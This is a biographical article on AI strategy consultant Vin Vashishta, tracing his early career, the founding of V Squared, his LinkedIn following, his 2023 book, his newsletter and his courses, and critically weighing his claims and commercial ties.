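# Vin Vashishta's career: founding V Squared and becoming an AI strategy commentator

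## From software engineering to founding V Squared, 1994 to 2015

Vin Vashishta is an American technology consultant who advises companies on making money from data and artificial intelligence (AI). He works mainly through V Squared (also written V-Squared), a consultancy he founded in 2012 after losing his job. Data professionals know him for his LinkedIn posts, which have a large following, and for a 2023 book on turning data into profit.

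Vashishta's field, data science, uses statistics and computing to draw predictions or decisions from data. Many of its methods come from machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. The result is called a model. Business intelligence (BI), which is older and simpler, consists of reports and dashboards that describe what has happened in a business. Vashishta distinguishes sharply between BI and the other two. In Firebolt's podcast interview *Vin Vashishta explains why we should stop using dashboards*, he described BI as data that each department gathers for its own displays, so that sales figures stay with the sales team. He argued that machine learning has to draw on data from the whole company and find patterns that are not obvious. He usually calls turning data or AI into revenue or savings "monetization". An AI strategy is a company's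 plan for where and why to use AI and how it will pay for itself.

Nearly all the evidence for Vashishta's early career is his own account, given in interviews and biographical notes, mostly years after the events. None comes from an employer, client or colleague, and his accounts do not always agree.

### Education and the AI slump of the 1990s

Vashishta wrote his first computer program at 12. In the author's note to *From Data To Profit* (2023), he wrote that the freedom to build anything he wanted hooked him. In a podcast interview, DataTalks.Club's *Monetize Machine Learning*, he also credited a couple of good teachers and an email address he had at that age because his mother worked at a university.

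*Mastering the Art of Data Science Strategy* (Sharma, 2023) reports that Vashishta planned to become a civil engineer like his father, but switched after taking a programming class in his first year of college, around 1994 or 1995. As a student he researched machine vision, which tries to make computers interpret images. In *Interview with Machine learning Consultant*, an undated interview posted by Gagan, he recalled that Microsoft had given his university a grant for this research and that he expected to go straight to Microsoft after graduating and work on AI. By the time he finished, companies had lost interest and no one would hire him for machine learning, so he went into ordinary software work.

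Accounts of when that slump happened differ. In Sharma's article, Vashishta graduated during the AI hype of the 1990s. He told DataTalks.Club that the boom came in the early 1990s and had collapsed before he graduated. Histories of AI usually date the collapse slightly earlier, to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the market for expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's rules) failed. If so, the boom was largely over before he took his first programming class. A graduate in the late 1990s could still have found very few firms hiring for machine learning, so his difficulty finding such work is believable even if the boom and bust did not fit the dates of his degree as closely as he remembers.

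Vashishta has described his field of study as computer science in one interview, machine learning in another and data science in a third. Only Stackforce's *Vin Vashishta*, a recruiting site's copy of his professional profile, names a degree and a university for his undergraduate years. It lists a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Nevada, Reno, from 1995 to 2000, and a master's in business administration (MBA) with an economics focus from California State University, Monterey Bay, from 2011 to 2013. Those details presumably came from Vashishta originally.

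Some of these discrepancies can be reconciled. In Gagan's interview he called computer science only "the first piece" of his education, so he could have switched to physics later, and a physics student could well have worked on machine vision. He must have applied the term "data science" in hindsight, since he has also said that he did not know it when he began doing the work around 2010. The profile's graduation year of 2000 conflicts slightly with his statements that he graduated in the 1990s.

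The MBA is better supported, because Vashishta told DataTalks.Club about it himself, saying that it focused on economics and that he has no PhD. He said he had run a business as a student and made "every mistake possible". He took corporate jobs partly to learn what he had done wrong, but came away more confused, so he went back to school to find out how businesses think. According to the profile's dates, he started the MBA more than a year before he left his last corporate job.

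### Software jobs and the casino project

Vashishta writes in his book that he began his career in 1996, working on databases and websites and installing PCs. If the profile's dates are right, he was still a student. In his first corporate job, he installed software and worked directly with clients, which he said in Sharma's article taught him the importance of delivering what software promises. He went on to write specifications, build networks, and work in engineering and product management before leading teams. He told Firebolt that this background kept him closer to execution than most data scientists, because software was the more mature technology and companies expected its teams to deliver more.

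For the names of his employers there is again only Stackforce, which lists three, all with jobs in Reno:

| Employer | Business | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameTech International | electronic bingo equipment | Team lead | August 2002 to February 2006 |
| Innotrac | order fulfilment for retailers | Senior engineer | February 2006 to April 2007 |
| WMS Gaming | slot machines | Senior principal | April 2007 to April 2012 |

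The years from 1996 to 2002 are unaccounted for. The three jobs total just under ten years, which fits the "decade in the corporate world" mentioned in his book.

In the book, Vashishta also mentions two layoffs in that decade, the second in 2012. He does not date the first, and it cannot be inferred from the profile, where each job starts in the month the last one ended. He writes that the layoffs convinced him he would not last anywhere if he produced "just technology" and no value, an idea that became the centre of his later consulting. He traces his interest in strategy instead to watching an employer go from industry leader to insolvency in two years. He does not name the company or give the years, and nothing else in his accounts identifies it.

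Vashishta returned to data work in 2010, at a company Gagan's interview describes as a casino gaming company. The profile's dates suggest it was WMS Gaming. One of his projects began collecting data across different casinos, which let the team follow a player from one casino to the next.

Marketers do much the same when they follow one user across several websites to learn which advertisement or page led to a purchase, a practice called attribution. Some of Vashishta's colleagues had worked in video games, where he says attribution was already common, and that experience helped the team see the parallel. He did not explain how the system matched players, how many casinos took part or what the company gained, so it is hard to judge how advanced the project was. It matters in his own story because he came away with a kind of analysis other businesses might pay for.

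He did not think of it as data science. He told DataTalks.Club that he and others outside Silicon Valley thought they had invented something, but they were reusing research papers from the 1990s and early 2000s and early Google tools such as MapReduce, a method for splitting a large computation across many machines. In Sharma's article he dates his first data science project to 2012, not 2010, perhaps because he was counting only work for clients.

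### The 2012 layoff and the founding

Vashishta has given at least four accounts of founding V Squared. In Sharma's article, he already had a side consulting practice and quickly made it his full-time business after the layoff. In Gagan's interview, there is no side practice. He spent a "chaotic" six weeks looking for a job, then realised he could do much of his old analysis for other companies and decided to start a business instead.

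*SDS 489* (2021), a SuperDataScience podcast interview, leaves the layoff out of its account. In this version, Vashishta had landed his first large client, which told him that vendors needed a registered business with a tax number and insurance. He chose "V Squared" because it was the best name he could come up with at three in the morning. The author's note in his book includes the layoff and adds that he started the company because he wanted to build data science products and no employer would give him the chance.

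These accounts could all be true. Vashishta could have been consulting on the side when he lost his job, looked for another for six weeks, then won a big contract and registered a company overnight because the client insisted. But the side practice suggests that he had customers before he needed them, while the job hunt suggests that self-employment was his second choice. The profile lists the WMS job as ending and V Squared as starting in the same month, April 2012, which leaves no room for a six-week search in between unless he began looking before the job formally ended or later tidied the dates. He doesn't say when he registered the company, which would help establish the order of events, and his accounts of the founding agree only on the year, 2012.

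The sources also differ slightly on whether Vashishta founded V Squared alone. A host of Firebolt's podcast said that he "kind of co-founded" the firm. Vashishta did not correct him, but then spoke of building "my consulting practice", and the other biographies mention no partner.

### The first years of work

The accounts also differ over what V Squared sold at the start. According to the book, its purpose was data science products. According to the profile that Stackforce copied, the firm has focused "exclusively" since 2012 on helping large companies monetize data and AI, and was one of the world's first consultancies to do only data and AI work. Supply Chain Now's short biography, *Vin Vashishta*, describes it as one of the world's oldest data and AI consulting firms. Neither the profile nor the biography names another firm for comparison.

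Vashishta describes his early work more modestly in interviews than in his book. In Sharma's article, he says it was more BI than data science, and that the statistical models came later. He told Firebolt that he spent the first couple of years caught up in clients' technology problems and neglected the business side. The interviews deserve more weight because a consultant who sells AI strategy gains nothing by admitting that he started with reports and basic technical work. The book's phrase "data science products" probably describes what he wanted to build and some of what he later did.

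His first client was in supply chain, and marketing work followed. Much of the job was persuasion, because companies had warehouses of data for reporting and saw no reason to collect more, or to collect it differently. He told DataTalks.Club that it was easy to call yourself a data scientist then, but "really hard to get people to pay you" for it. He also had to learn sales and marketing from scratch, and found that he hated sales but enjoyed marketing.

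Vashishta wrote his early models in C, C++ and Java because the technology was so limited that he had to optimize everything. Those languages gave him close control over speed and memory, but without today's ready-made libraries he had to write much more of each model himself. Amazon had been renting out computing power since 2006, but the range of cloud services in 2012 was much smaller than it is now. Only very large companies had data at scale, so they were his early clients. Small and midsize businesses did not approach him until around 2016.

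The lesson Vashishta returns to most often from this period came from scientists who criticized his models. He told DataTalks.Club that he had supported the models with statistics, and the scientists answered that he was "not modeling anything except for the data" and had merely put the data into another form. He called these critics, whom he did not name, smart and somewhat abrasive.

Their objection is standard. A data scientist usually trains a model on one part of a dataset and tests it on another. A good score shows that the model has learned patterns that hold across the dataset, but those patterns may be accidents of how the data was collected. Suppose a model predicts late deliveries from the supplier's name and does well on the test. If the real cause is a congested port that those suppliers share, the model will fail when they ship by another route. In Gagan's interview, Vashishta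 uses "validation" to mean going out and proving that the model works, beyond any score chosen in advance.

In the procedure he took from the scientists, the first model is a hypothesis about how something works. The researcher then examines what each input contributes to the model, which is what Vashishta means by explainability. This often reveals something unexpected about the system, in this example the port. An experiment can confirm or refute the finding, and the result shows what data to gather for the next model.

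This is sound practice, though he overstates how much it differs from what others do. He complained to DataTalks.Club that most data scientists are "stuck in statistics" and do not understand research, yet the design of experiments is itself a branch of statistics. He also cites older models in climatology and environmental science as ones that could be mathematically proven correct, but climate scientists mostly test their models against observations. According to Sharma, he did learn from the experience that some problems need only a quick answer, while others need a model reliable enough to justify the slower work.

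The slower work was expensive, which pushed him toward AI strategy. He told Firebolt that his early projects succeeded technically but needed bigger budgets to continue, and someone had to justify the expense. He estimated to SuperDataScience that an advanced project could take six to twelve months and several million dollars, so senior executives had to agree to it, and they wanted to know how it would earn the money back. Without AI strategy, he could not get anyone to "sign the check" for the projects he wanted to build. By 2015, he says, he had Fortune 500 clients who no longer needed convincing, and that year he began to gain a following on social media.

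## Consulting, teaching and a LinkedIn following, 2015 to 2022

Large companies were now convinced, but some clients wanted machine learning without needing it. Vashishta told Gagan that he turned clients down more often than they turned him down, because he often could not set them up to succeed from the start. Some thought they wanted machine learning but were after something else. Others already had a project they called machine learning, and he had to tell them it was "just advanced analytics". He then taught the team and helped build the models.

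He later guessed that simple reports or basic descriptive models could handle perhaps 90% of business uses of data, in AtScale's *Data Strategy, Data Monetization, and More with Vin Vashishta*, a podcast interview recorded around the end of 2022. A retailer that wants to know which shops ran out of stock last month needs a report. To predict next month's shortages, it may need a model and people to monitor it. Vashishta argued on Experiencing Data (2022), a podcast about data products, that each step from ordinary software to analytics to data science costs more and is less certain to work, so each needs its own justification.

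### How an engagement worked

Vashishta began consulting engagements by looking at the client's business model, which he defined in SuperDataScience's *Monetizing Machine Learning* (2021) as the way a company turns resources into something customers will pay more for than it cost to make. He then looked at the operating model, meaning how each person's work contributes to what the customer buys, before discussing what AI could improve.

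He said most data science projects only made a company's existing work cheaper. He called this "internal rate of return", although in finance the term means the discount rate at which a project breaks even. He wanted clients to go further and build products whose customers pay for a model's predictions. To keep competitors from copying such a product, the company needs a model or data set that nobody else has.

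He traced that idea to the casino project. He told AtScale that each casino had kept its loyalty-card records to itself. The owners at first hated seeing the records combined, then asked for access.

Vashishta described to DataTalks.Club a chain of decisions that takes a project from research to maintenance. A product manager who understands machine learning sits in on strategy planning, picks out a problem and writes a rough business case. A researcher gets a small budget, perhaps two weeks' worth, to find out whether a model could solve it. An architect then estimates what the model would cost to build and run. The product manager works out the likely return, decides whether to stop or ask senior executives for more money, and repeats that decision at each later checkpoint.

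The architect's estimate matters because a model's first version can be misleadingly cheap. Vashishta said that many models need continuous retraining after three or four months in use, which is expensive. A company that counts only the development cost could approve a model that loses money every month it runs.

This work depended on senior executives, so he spent much of his time with them. The routine he described in Gagan's interview included a few hours of strategy calls a day, two or three hours building or reviewing a model, and an executive seminar every two weeks. By the time of the AtScale interview, he had given up model building for strategy. He told The Data Engineering Show, Firebolt's podcast, that a data team thinking of hiring him first had to get its executives' attention, either by delivering a few projects that visibly raised profits or by frightening executives who had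 promised investors results from AI.

The teaching took longer at larger companies. Vashishta told Gagan that at a startup he could meet everyone involved one to one, and they might learn the whole process in about six months. A large company might need two years. There he started with the teams behind a single product line and worked out a detailed process with them, and those teams then taught others.

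If Vashishta took six months to teach one team, and each trained team then taught another every six months, eight teams would know the process after two years. He would reach only four by teaching them all himself at the same pace. Vashishta concluded that a large company sees its return on roughly the same timeline as a startup. That conclusion is optimistic because it assumes that busy teams have time to teach and do it as well as he does, and because a team that knows the process still has to find a product that makes money. He gave no client results to support it.

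### Clients and claims of value

The clients Vashishta names most often are the aircraft maker Airbus, the engineering group Siemens, Walmart and the bank JPMorgan Chase. All four appear in the notes to the Infinite Curiosity Pod episode *Vin Vashishta on injecting reality into machine learning products*, which Podknife dates to June 2022, and on AtScale's author page *Vin Vashista*, which has posts from December 2022 to February 2023. The copy of his profile on Stackforce, from spring 2026, adds the oilfield services company SLB. He does not name his smaller clients.

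None of these companies appears to have confirmed the work publicly. That proves little, since consultants often sign confidentiality agreements, but it means the list rests on his word. Podcast hosts who praised his client list had not necessarily checked it. Jon Krohn, who interviewed him for SuperDataScience, said on air that he did not know the specific clients but was sure they were "in the big leagues".

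Vashishta told DataTalks.Club in 2021 that he had one client in Germany and dealt mostly with its US division, which could describe Siemens. Walmart's name needs more care because it also appears in lists of his followers, and a company can follow a consultant online without hiring him. KDnuggets' *Top 10 Active Big Data, Data Science, Machine Learning Influencers on LinkedIn* (2017) described him as "followed by" Walmart, Accenture, Microsoft and IBM.

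His claims about results have changed over the years and use different measures. One is on the page for a certification course at High ROI Data Science, his teaching business. The page probably dates from about 2022, because it credits him with ten years in data science.

| Source | Date | Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | 2021 | Built and brought to market products with hundreds of millions of dollars in annual recurring revenue | Sales of products he worked on |
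| High ROI Data Science | About 2022 | Built strategies for 10 of the world's largest companies, 21 small and midsize firms and 3 startups | Number of clients, not results |
| AtScale | 2022 to 2023 | Helped clients deliver products with over $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and built data teams of 5 to 30 people | Clients' sales, and size of teams |
| Stackforce | Spring 2026 | Engagements that delivered over $4 billion in value | Undefined |

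Annual recurring revenue is income, such as subscription fees, that a company expects to collect again every year. It is not profit, and here it belongs to the clients, not V Squared. It also does not isolate Vashishta's contribution, since a product that sells $100 million a year with his help might have sold $90 million without it. The 2021 wording does not limit the claim to V Squared's clients, so it could include products from his years as an employee.

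The $4 billion could mean revenue, savings or both, over any number of years. It does not necessarily mean his work has increased sharply since 2022, because four products with annual sales of $100 million each would bring in $4 billion over ten years. Without a definition, the figure is not useful for comparing him with other consultants.

### From Twitter to LinkedIn

Vashishta's public reputation began around the time his client base grew. Harpreet Sahota, who hosts the podcast The Artists of Data Science, dates Vashishta's recognition as an expert to 2015, while the High ROI Data Science course page dates it to 2014. Vashishta recalled in the AtScale interview that around 2015 he had a score of about 87 out of 100 on Klout, a service that rated people's influence on social media. His interviewer, Dave Mariani, a former vice president of engineering at Klout, called that "celebrity status".

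Vashishta at first had more followers on Twitter than on LinkedIn. In September 2017, KDnuggets counted 37,500 on Twitter and 14,000 on LinkedIn, and the LinkedIn count placed him tenth among active LinkedIn voices in the field. Bernard Marr, who ranked first, had 1.1 million. KDnuggets also called Vashishta an "influencer for IBM, Intel" and other brands, which suggests a marketing relationship. His course page lists both companies among those that have called him an expert, so their praise may not have been independent.

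Krohn put Vashishta's LinkedIn following at over 100,000 in July 2021, at least seven times his 2017 Twitter count. It had passed 150,000 by January 2023, according to Let's Talk AI's *25+ years of experience, Choose your clients, Growth mindset, Building a team* (2023). Freeman's *Who is Vin Vashishta?* gives the latest count, about 203,000, up from 154,000 two years earlier. That profile is undated but seems to come from late 2025.

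In between, LinkedIn named Vashishta a Top Voice, a title it gives to selected members who post on a subject. Sahota introduced him as one of the 2019 Top Voices for data science. Vashishta appeared on Sahota's podcast 13 times between April 2020 and June 2021, including 12 group question-and-answer sessions. Sahota then recommended him to Krohn.

Registrations for DataTalks.Club's online conference jumped right after Vashishta posted about it, the host told him. Vashishta replied that data scientists build marketing models for a living and should use what they know.

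It is less clear that the audience brought him consulting work. He treated social media as his marketing and usually started on it at about five in the morning. He aimed his LinkedIn profile at chief executives, and told DataTalks.Club that he put recurring revenue near the top because that language gets a budget. But he said on Data Transformers Podcast's *Data Science career advice, future trends, and LinkedIn Top Voice Vin Vashishta* (2020), according to its notes, that becoming a Top Voice had made him more visible but may not have added much to his business, because he wrote about one thing and did another for a living.

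The likely reason is that his career advice drew a lot of attention from people looking for data science jobs, who buy courses but do not hire strategy consultants. His following therefore probably helped his teaching more than his consulting.

He differed from other commentators mostly in his manner. Sahota's introduction mentions his "blunt talk" about machine learning, bias, hiring and how to make projects pay. Freeman, who works for the influencer-marketing firm Favikon, describes posts full of cartoons, checklists and contrarian opinions, though her profile also pitches him to brands. He was just as blunt in person. On The Data Engineering Show, whose hosts included a co-founder of Sisense, a company that sells dashboards, he said he had never seen a dashboard that earned back its cost.

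His bluntness sometimes made him less accurate. He told SuperDataScience that credit bureaus know about every transaction a person makes, down to a switch from chocolate muffins to bran. Credit files mainly record loans, balances and payments, but bureaus such as Experian also sell marketing data about consumers, so his worry about privacy was still reasonable.

### Why he thought data science was in trouble

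In April 2020 Vashishta appeared on The Artists of Data Science's *Data Science is Doomed, But WE Can Save It*. Sahota's notes list the complaints they discussed, including job advertisements that require one person to have a whole team's skills, and data scientists who can build a model on their own computer but struggle to put it into everyday use. Vashishta made the case most fully in two long interviews in 2021.

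His main argument was that companies now needed revenue from machine learning to justify its cost. He told DataTalks.Club that companies new to the field were shocked by data scientists' salaries and the extra software they needed, while more experienced companies were shocked by the cost of keeping complex models running. He said both groups had started with projects that interested their technical staff.

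His remedy was to describe every project in the terms executives already use. He said a chief executive might approve $100,000 for a project expected to bring in $10 million to $12 million a year. This is a clear example of how to talk to executives but a poor guide to what projects return. Few investments pay back a hundredfold in a year, and $100,000 is far below his own estimate of what an advanced project costs.

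Vashishta did not think every project had to make money. He argued that a company that understands research can accept ten failures if one success opens a new market. His example of a sensible failure was Amazon's health care effort, which he said the company had just abandoned. Amazon soon returned to health care, buying the clinic chain One Medical in 2023.

The other half of his argument was about people. Asked by a SuperDataScience listener for the five skills companies most needed and could not find, Vashishta named:

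- strategy, especially knowing how machine learning can make money
- communication that leads to a decision or a result
- getting requirements out of colleagues who do not know what a model can do
- leadership, which he distinguished from being the most technical person on the team
- software engineering good enough to put a model into reliable use

Vashishta said that bootcamps, which are short training courses, were preparing many graduates for the routine work that new tools were starting to automate. He told the Data Transformers Podcast that employers write job advertisements badly and then hire someone different from the person they described, so applicants should show what they can build instead of listing what they know.

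He had a commercial interest in the list, since he was selling or preparing courses on several of the same skills. He told Krohn this, and said he chose the subjects because he had trouble hiring people who knew them. He may still have been right about the shortage, but his evidence was his own experience as an employer and consultant, not a survey.

Vashishta also expected causal inference to become important. Its methods work out what an action would change, as opposed to what tends to happen alongside it. When Krohn asked him to recommend a book, he chose Scott Cunningham's *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, saying that the subject would change how data scientists design experiments and would make their results more useful.

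Pricing, which he called the hardest problem he had worked on, shows why. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a toy every December and sells more of it. A model trained on those sales will link low prices with high demand, but it cannot separate the effect of the discount from that of Christmas. To set next year's price, the shop needs to know how the discount alone affects sales. It could find out by discounting the toy in a randomly chosen half of its branches and comparing their sales with the rest.

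A company that reprices millions of items can also lose a great deal of money if it mistakenly lists one product at a penny. Vashishta's solution was to have software pick out the 10 or 20 strangest-looking price changes for staff to check before they take effect.

His forecast about causal inference was sensible but not daring. Large web companies already ran experiments constantly, and three months after the interview Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the Nobel prize in economics for their work on causal methods. Vashishta added the claim that ordinary companies would need these methods too.

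He was warier about models meant to do good. A US Department of Justice competition had invited people to predict which former prisoners in Georgia would reoffend. He told SuperDataScience that he opened the data and saw race among the most prominent inputs. He feared that well-meaning researchers would build old prejudices into sentencing or bail. The danger is real, but deleting the race column would not remove it, because a model can infer race from other details, such as a person's neighbourhood. Analysts also need data on race to check whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

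In 2020 he also predicted, on the Data Transformers Podcast, that attacks on AI models would be a huge topic within a couple of years, and he described hackers slipping "poison" into a model along with its data. Attacks on models did become a major concern, but much of the attention has gone to a different method, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads.

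### The start of the courses

Vashishta's teaching grew out of the same complaint about missing skills. When it began depends on the source:

- The High ROI Data Science page has him teaching technical and non-technical audiences since 2007, and launching the course business in 2019.
- His profile on Stackforce dates his training of professionals to 2017 and the course business to October 2019.
- According to the June 2022 notes from Infinite Curiosity Pod, he began teaching business strategy to data scientists four years earlier, so around 2018.

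His 2021 statements complicate all of these. He told DataTalks.Club that he was building a strategy course "on the side" and had begun with a glossary. In July he told Krohn that the course was on sale at The ML Rebellion, his website for articles and videos, alongside only a few other courses. The High ROI Data Science site would open near the end of that summer.

The simplest explanation is that he taught clients and small groups from 2017 or 2018, set up a teaching business in 2019, and opened an online school in 2021. If so, the early dates refer to teaching he did alongside consulting, and courses became a substantial second line of work only at the end of this period.

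In 2021 he was preparing classes on leading data teams, explaining how models reach their results, and running models on devices such as phones instead of in data centres. He kept separate websites for consulting, articles and courses because an earlier site meant for everyone had confused visitors. He told Krohn that the consulting site was still so bad that clients who saw it would never have booked him.

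## The book, the newsletter and advisory work since 2023

Wiley published Vashishta's book, *From Data to Profit*, in July 2023. ChatGPT had come out eight months earlier, and many executives who had ignored data science now wanted AI. The book gave them much of the advice he had been giving clients and students.

### The argument of the book

According to Wiley's description, Vashishta argues that false starts have left people in data science jaded. He says that to get value from their data, companies need executives, strategists and technical staff to work as partners. He wants companies to create jobs for people who connect those groups, such as data product managers and data strategists.

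He also expects companies to hand over more decisions to models. A shop's stock software might at first only show what is running low, then recommend an order, and eventually place it. Each step saves work but makes mistakes more expensive, so executives as well as engineers have to decide how far to go.

Vashishta offers two frameworks for the organization itself, a "3-Phase Data Organizational Development Framework" and a "Core-Rim" framework of three main groups of people. Wiley's description doesn't explain the phases or the groups. Many companies start with analysts scattered across departments, gather them into one central team, and later send some back while the central team keeps the shared tools and standards. The frameworks' names would fit that pattern, with data specialists at the core and business units at the rim, though he may define them differently.

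Vashishta makes the chief executive responsible for maintaining the company's culture during the change. He also argues that companies with a plan for the whole business have done far better from AI than those that adopt it piecemeal. That may be true, but the comparison is hard to interpret, because a rich, well-run company can more easily afford such a plan and would probably have done better anyway.

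Vashishta has said that practitioners missed having code in the book, while executives and sales teams found it useful. Practitioners had some reason to expect code, since Wiley recommends the book to data professionals and lists technical implementation among its subjects. His account is hard to check because independent reviews are hard to find and booksellers mostly repeat Wiley's description.

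His advisory work in 2023 included explaining technology news to clients, and he gave the example of what Apple's new chips meant for running AI on a watch. A model that runs on the watch can work without an internet connection, keeps the wearer's data on the device and adds nothing to the developer's cloud bill. It also has to be small enough for the watch's memory and battery. A company planning a health app would want to know this before choosing what to build, even if it never designs a chip or trains a model.

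### From dashboards to knowledge

Vashishta also judges dashboards by what they earn. He had told The Data Engineering Show that he had never seen one pay for itself. A dashboard earns nothing until someone notices a problem in it and does something differently. If the sales team would have cut the price without the chart, the chart only added cost.

This is a good test before building another dashboard, but his conclusion is too sweeping. A warning that prevents one bad decision can be worth a lot, even though nobody records the avoided loss. His conclusion also seems to conflict with his view that simple reports and basic models are enough for most business uses of data. He could hold both views if he objects mainly to permanent displays that few people use, and not to reports that answer a particular question.

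By 2024 he was urging companies to manage knowledge as well as data. In *Engineering Knowledge Graphs For Abstract Business Systems In The Real-World*, Vashishta (2024) described business as a combination of prediction and optimization. He argued that nothing works if different parts of a company predict the same system differently or optimize it for different outcomes. Suppose the sales team expects to sell 1,000 bicycles and promises fast delivery, while the warehouse, which has been told to keep stock low, plans for 600. Both teams may have accurate data, but they lack a shared account of how orders, stock and delivery times affect one another.

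A knowledge graph is one way to write down part of that account. It records things and the relationships between them, such as which customer bought which product and which supplier the product depends on. In *Process Reengineering For Agents & AI Platforms*, Vashishta (2025) explained that raw data is not enough because the people who run a process know what its numbers mean, but outsiders do not, and AI needs the same context an outsider would.

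He has since decided that a knowledge graph is not enough either, at least for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Agentic Architecture* (Vashishta, 2026) gives the example of an organization chart, which shows who is a director and who is a vice president, but not what causes a director to become a vice president. He would therefore add a structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed to represent what happens when someone changes part of a system.

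Such a model has an equation for each quantity, showing what determines it. Take again the suppliers whose deliveries are late because they share a congested port. Congestion C depends on the route R, and delivery time D depends on congestion. With U and V standing for all other influences, the model is:

- C = g(R, V)
- D = f(C, U)

An analyst predicts the effect of a new route by setting R to that route, keeping both equations unchanged and calculating D. Looking up past deliveries on the new route could give a different answer, because the suppliers that used it may have been faster for other reasons. A knowledge graph would show which suppliers use which port, but not how many days the change would save.

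This develops the interest in causal inference that he showed in 2021, and it makes sense for decisions that are expensive to test. But Vashishta goes too far when he writes that agents that only describe "cannot be trusted to do work". A coding agent can run a program, see that it fails and fix it without any formal causal model of the business. Causal models are also difficult to get right, as Vashishta acknowledges when he warns that methods for finding causes in historical data may describe what happened without revealing the mechanism.

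He wrote that he was drawing on published research to get around his non-disclosure agreements. That supports the idea that confidentiality explains the lack of public confirmation from his clients, but it also means readers cannot see how well the approach has worked for those clients.

### Redesigning work for AI agents

One of the book's chapters is titled "There Is No Finish Line", and Vashishta returned to that idea in July 2025. He argued that most methods for redesigning business processes assume a company can transform itself once and then rest for five years or more. In his view, new technologies now arrive too quickly for that, so companies have to keep changing while they operate.

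His evidence is a list of disruptive technologies with dates, from the internet in 1998 to quantum computing in 2033. The list supports his claim that there has been no five-year break, but gives less support to his claim that the cycles are accelerating. The entries up to 2025 are three or four years apart, and the gaps shrink only in the part that was still a forecast. The later entries include more technologies, but he chose what to include.

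His practical point about processes is stronger. Many redesign methods begin with a complete map of how the company works, and Vashishta wrote that most businesses have nothing close to one. Asking the staff does not fully solve this, because experts leave out steps that seem obvious to them and some people mislead the mapmakers to protect their areas of control. Managers who dislike a disruptive redesign stop answering meeting requests and eventually declare success to end the work.

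He blames high failure rates on companies that force AI into processes designed for something else. He recommends redesigning the process while collecting the information an agent will need, since the two jobs overlap. One of his methods is to run a model "in shadow", which usually means that it makes decisions alongside the staff but its decisions aren't carried out. If an insurer's model would have rejected a claim that an experienced adjuster approved, someone can ask the adjuster why and may learn of a rule that nobody had written down.

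By 2026 he had a standard exercise for starting an agent project. In a post that Reletter's *High ROI AI* summarizes, he and the client map a real workflow task by task and decide what an agent can do, what it can't and what it shouldn't. An agent handling refunds might be able to check a receipt but not inspect a damaged sofa. It might also be able to refuse a grieving customer's request, though the company would want a person to do that. The exercise fits his criticism of the older methods, because mapping one workflow is much more realistic than mapping the entire company.

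He warns in the post's title that agents are first replacing the work that used to get people promoted. A few days earlier he had written about layoffs at Cloudflare and Meta, arguing that too many people focus on AI replacing workers when "that is not what is happening". The two posts are compatible if agents take over tasks while executives decide which jobs to cut, but their headlines are more alarming than that. The layoffs post seems to have been by far the most popular of the five recent ones on Reletter, with apparently 101 likes compared with 23 for the next highest.

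Pricing is another subject Vashishta has kept up since his early consulting. In August 2025 he argued in *High ROI AI* that software companies struggle to make money from AI if they keep charging per user. For example, if a customer pays $100 a month for each of 50 support staff, the software company receives $5,000 a month. If its AI lets the customer manage with 10 staff, the company receives only $1,000 for a more useful product that probably costs more to run. Charging for each problem solved would avoid this, though the two companies would have to agree on what counts as solved.

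### The newsletter and its commercial ties

These posts appeared in Vashishta's Substack newsletter, High ROI AI, which he started around 2021. It was originally called High ROI Data Science, like his course business, and the directory SideStack still lists it under that name. The newsletter had its new name by September 2025.

In June 2026 Reletter counted 721 issues and "hundreds" of paid subscribers. It lists the newsletter as twice-weekly, though 721 issues in about five years is nearly three a week. Some posts are free, and others are partly or wholly for paid subscribers. Even 999 paid subscribers would be less than half of one percent of his LinkedIn following, so the newsletter probably brings in modest income by itself, but it also advertises his courses.

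His Stackforce profile lists "700+ published articles of original research". If that refers to the newsletter, it overstates how much of the writing is original research, since the ten posts on the newsletter's home page in September 2025 included a list of papers worth reading and an announcement that a course was about to start. Judging by their titles and summaries, those ten posts and the five from 2026 that Reletter lists are mainly about business, careers and how to build AI systems, and none are about AI safety or regulation.

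In one of the 2026 posts, Vashishta promises to cut a company's "token budget" by 80% in three steps. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI providers use to measure and charge for use. According to Reletter, he wrote that he had been giving the same 90-minute consultation on this at least three times a week for months. Reletter's summary does not include the three steps.

A wasteful company could save that much. If it uses an expensive model for everything, and a model that costs a tenth as much can do 90% of the work well enough, moving that work cuts its bill by 81%. A company that already matches its models to its tasks would save much less.

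Vashishta was also writing a series on local AI, meaning models that run on a company's own computers. His commercial ties matter most on this subject. On Stackforce he discloses that he is a Dell Pro Precision Ambassador, an NVIDIA Partner and a Gartner Ambassador. Dell sells workstations under the Precision brand and NVIDIA makes processors for running AI, so a reader who moves work from a cloud service to a local machine may well buy from both companies. The advice could still be right, especially for a business with steady use or confidential data, but a reader would need to compare the full cost of the hardware and staff with the cloud bill to judge it.

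The profile does not specify whether any of the three pays him. It also lists NVIDIA among the organizations that have recognized him, so that recognition is not fully independent. He has a link to Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology and is one of the main sources of opinion in his market.

Salesforce paid for at least one article, an August 2025 post on how to succeed with AI agents. Vashishta told readers that the sponsorship was why the article was free. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it benefits when companies adopt them. A seller would not obviously choose his view that many agent projects fail, though it can also gain from an article that blames failures on how customers use the product.

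### Present roles and courses

In 2026 Vashishta's main jobs were chief executive and AI strategist of V Squared, and founder and principal instructor of HROI Certification Training, the current name for the course business on his profile. The biography published with his book had listed him as V Squared's chief revenue officer and technical strategist. According to High ROI Data Science, some clients also bring him in as an interim chief data officer to build and lead their data teams while they grow.

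High ROI Data Science's *Courses & Certifications* listed eight courses in July 2026, at a total price of $2,945:

| Course | Price |
|---|---|
| Data & AI Technical Strategist Certification | $595 |
| Data & AI Product Management: From 0 To ROI | $595 |
| Executive Presence and C-Level Influence | $400 |
| Strategic Executive Leadership Certification | $395 |
| AI Opportunity Discovery | $295 |
| AI & Agentic Platform Monetization | $295 |
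| The Value Centric Data Professional Certification | $195 |
| Pragmatic Business For Technical Founders | $175 |

The list changes with the market. In March it still included a course on making money from models like ChatGPT. By July that course was gone, and the course on influencing executives had been added.

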